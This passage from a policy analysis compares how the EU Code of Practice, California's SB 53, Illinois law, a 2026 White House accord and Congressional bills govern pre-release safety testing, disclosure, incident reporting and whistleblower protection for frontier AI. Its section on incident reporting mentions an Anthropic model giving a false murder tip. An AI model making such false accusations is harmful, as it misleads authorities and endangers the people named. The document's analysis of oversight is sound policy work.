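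The Code sets no minimum for the computing power used in tests, which alone would let a company call almost any budget adequate. But a separate rule requires testers to bring out at least as much of the model's ability as a relevant attacker could. AISI's longer hacking runs cost about $10 each on average, which a criminal group could easily afford, so a developer that stopped its tests much earlier to save money would have trouble justifying its result.

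The developer also has to tell the AI Office what access and resources it gave its own testers and outside evaluators. No AI company appears to publish this information in full. The state laws set no comparable minimum for testers' staff or computing power.

### Time

The appendix treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most dangers and testing methods. OpenAI reportedly ran its main safety tests of GPT-4o in one week. The 20-day figure is an example, so a company may be able to defend a shorter test, but testers can cite it when a manager wants results sooner.

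The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, but this doesn't in itself slow releases. A company that releases a new model every 16 days can still comply by testing several at once or using the exemption for similar models. The Code also requires lighter tests at trigger points during development. The company may set these points by time, computing power, stage of development or who has access. It could therefore open a model to its staff after much lighter testing than the public release requires.

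The regulator has less time than the testers to assess a model. A company must send the AI Office its report by the time it releases the model. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 business days, so the AI Office may finish reading about a danger weeks after people have started using the model. It could then order a withdrawal, but that would not help if the developer had already published the weights.

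In the United States, a June 2026 executive order invites, but does not require, companies to give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order expressly bars its use to impose licensing. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected to an earlier version of the plan because a review with no consequences isn't meaningful oversight. That is a little too strong, since companies have fixed flaws that government testers reported privately, though those flaws took little effort to fix.

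### Disclosure

The AI Office receives much more than the public does. A company's report on a model must explain why the risks are acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable, and how the company decided to go ahead. It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the result themselves. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

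Outside evaluators' reports also go into the file, and the evaluators control their publication, subject to confidentiality agreements. The Code gives firmer rights to researchers who test a model after its release than to evaluators who negotiate contracts before a launch. A company can't normally delay publication of these researchers' findings by more than 30 business days, and can't retaliate against them if they follow basic rules of conduct.

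CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries matter because most of the public has no other way to find out about models that only employees use. But they go to officials, and the law doesn't require the company to run any particular test first.

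Illinois will require developers to publish redacted summaries of their yearly audits and send the full reports to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. From January 2027, the state will also forbid material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or following the framework.

All these systems have deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the 72 days that Anthropic took to discover its model's false murder tip, even if the law had classed the tip as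 a serious incident.

### Protection of staff

The Code asks companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and lists indicators of one, though a company doesn't have to adopt them all. They include leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys on whether people feel able to raise concerns, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against anyone who reports a risk to the authorities. The yearly reminders address a real problem, since most insiders didn't know whether their employer had such a policy.

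Separate EU law protects whistleblowers, but the chairs of the drafting group thought it had gaps and asked for a dedicated channel for them to report to the AI Office. The office opened one in November 2025.

SB 53 is narrower and stronger. It protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, including those who run safety evaluations. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter. A product engineer who discovers the same danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

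Starting in 2028, Illinois will require anonymous reporting channels and ban retaliation. Such laws protect a tester who reports a catastrophic danger, but they do much less in the more common case of a tester who is passed over for promotion after delaying a launch over an ambiguous score.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each promised four layers of control:

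1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

This resembles the Code's division of responsibility but lacks its detail. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It also contains no decision rule, so a company could keep every promise in it and still release a model that its auditor thought dangerous.

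Trump's "super intelligence" accord, which six AI chief executives signed, is not legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

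On December 3 the White House announced that the companies in the accord had agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31 too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, the deadline makes it embarrassing to do nothing, but it also leaves little time to find a good auditor.

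The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, because competitors would be agreeing on how to run their businesses, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

A formal standards body might reduce that risk. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. The proposal was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and federal law requires most brokers to join. Without a similar law, an AI body could discipline only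 companies willing to remain members. The proposal has not become law, so it cannot be enforced.

### Bills before Congress

Three bills would go further, but none is law.

| Bill | Who would evaluate models | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
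| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release judged unacceptably dangerous |

The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The bills differ most in what happens if nobody acts. Under MONITOR, a company can't release a model until someone approves it. Under the version of FRONTIER introduced in July, the government could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that disobeyed would face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Officials would have had to notice the danger and justify stepping in before it was too late. Even Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wanted the government to be able to intervene earlier.

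SAFE would have government staff test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most provisions would take effect after 18 months, but emergency orders to halt would be available almost immediately.

### What legal duties can change

The best argument for legislation is that it can bind every competitor at once. In the earlier game between two companies, each earned 10 from its customers, and an expected penalty of more than 1 would remove the gain from cutting tests short.

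Current fines are well below this. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for a single violation, which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to 3% of its revenue, or $600 million, but that amounts to only 0.3 in the game. The EU's threat to withdraw a model from its market is stronger. If Europe supplied a fifth of the company's revenue, losing that market would amount to 2. So the EU's power over market access probably matters more than its fines, provided companies believe the AI Office would use it.

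Laws can also influence decisions in ways other than fines. A safety officer is in a better position to object to a launch if they can tell the chief executive that it would be illegal, rather than only unwise. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework because of these laws.

Critics worry that companies will produce documents without making their systems safer. The risk is greatest where an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, because a vague framework is easy to follow. Auditors who go further are criticised for relying on their own judgement. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet is right that these judgements are subjective, as METR's disagreements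 with Anthropic showed, but somebody has to make them, and at present it is usually the company that wants to launch the model.

A law can also lock in methods that soon go out of date. If legislators had limited hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens in 2024, the limit would have seemed reasonable, but by 2026 the tests would have missed most of what the best models could do. The Code avoids this by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, and its drafters wanted the Commission to review it about every two years. But when the wording is flexible, a company and a regulator can argue for months about what "adequate" means while the model is on sale. Fathom proposes licensing competing evaluators, who could improve their methods without a new law. If developers choose among them, competition could also make evaluators lenient, so the government would have to check their work and withdraw licences.

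Legal duties can strengthen a company's incentive not to look for dangers, and this is the hardest problem to fix. A company can lose its exemption from outside evaluation because of a high score on the Code's quick tests. In California, a voluntary audit may help a developer in court, but it could help the other side if it found a fault that the developer ignored. The Code reduces the incentive by not treating an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, and by making companies show the AI Office how they tested. Liability of the kind proposed in the SAFE AI Act could reduce it further if it applied whether or not the developer knew of the danger. A company that skipped a test would then still have to pay for an accident that the test might have helped it prevent.
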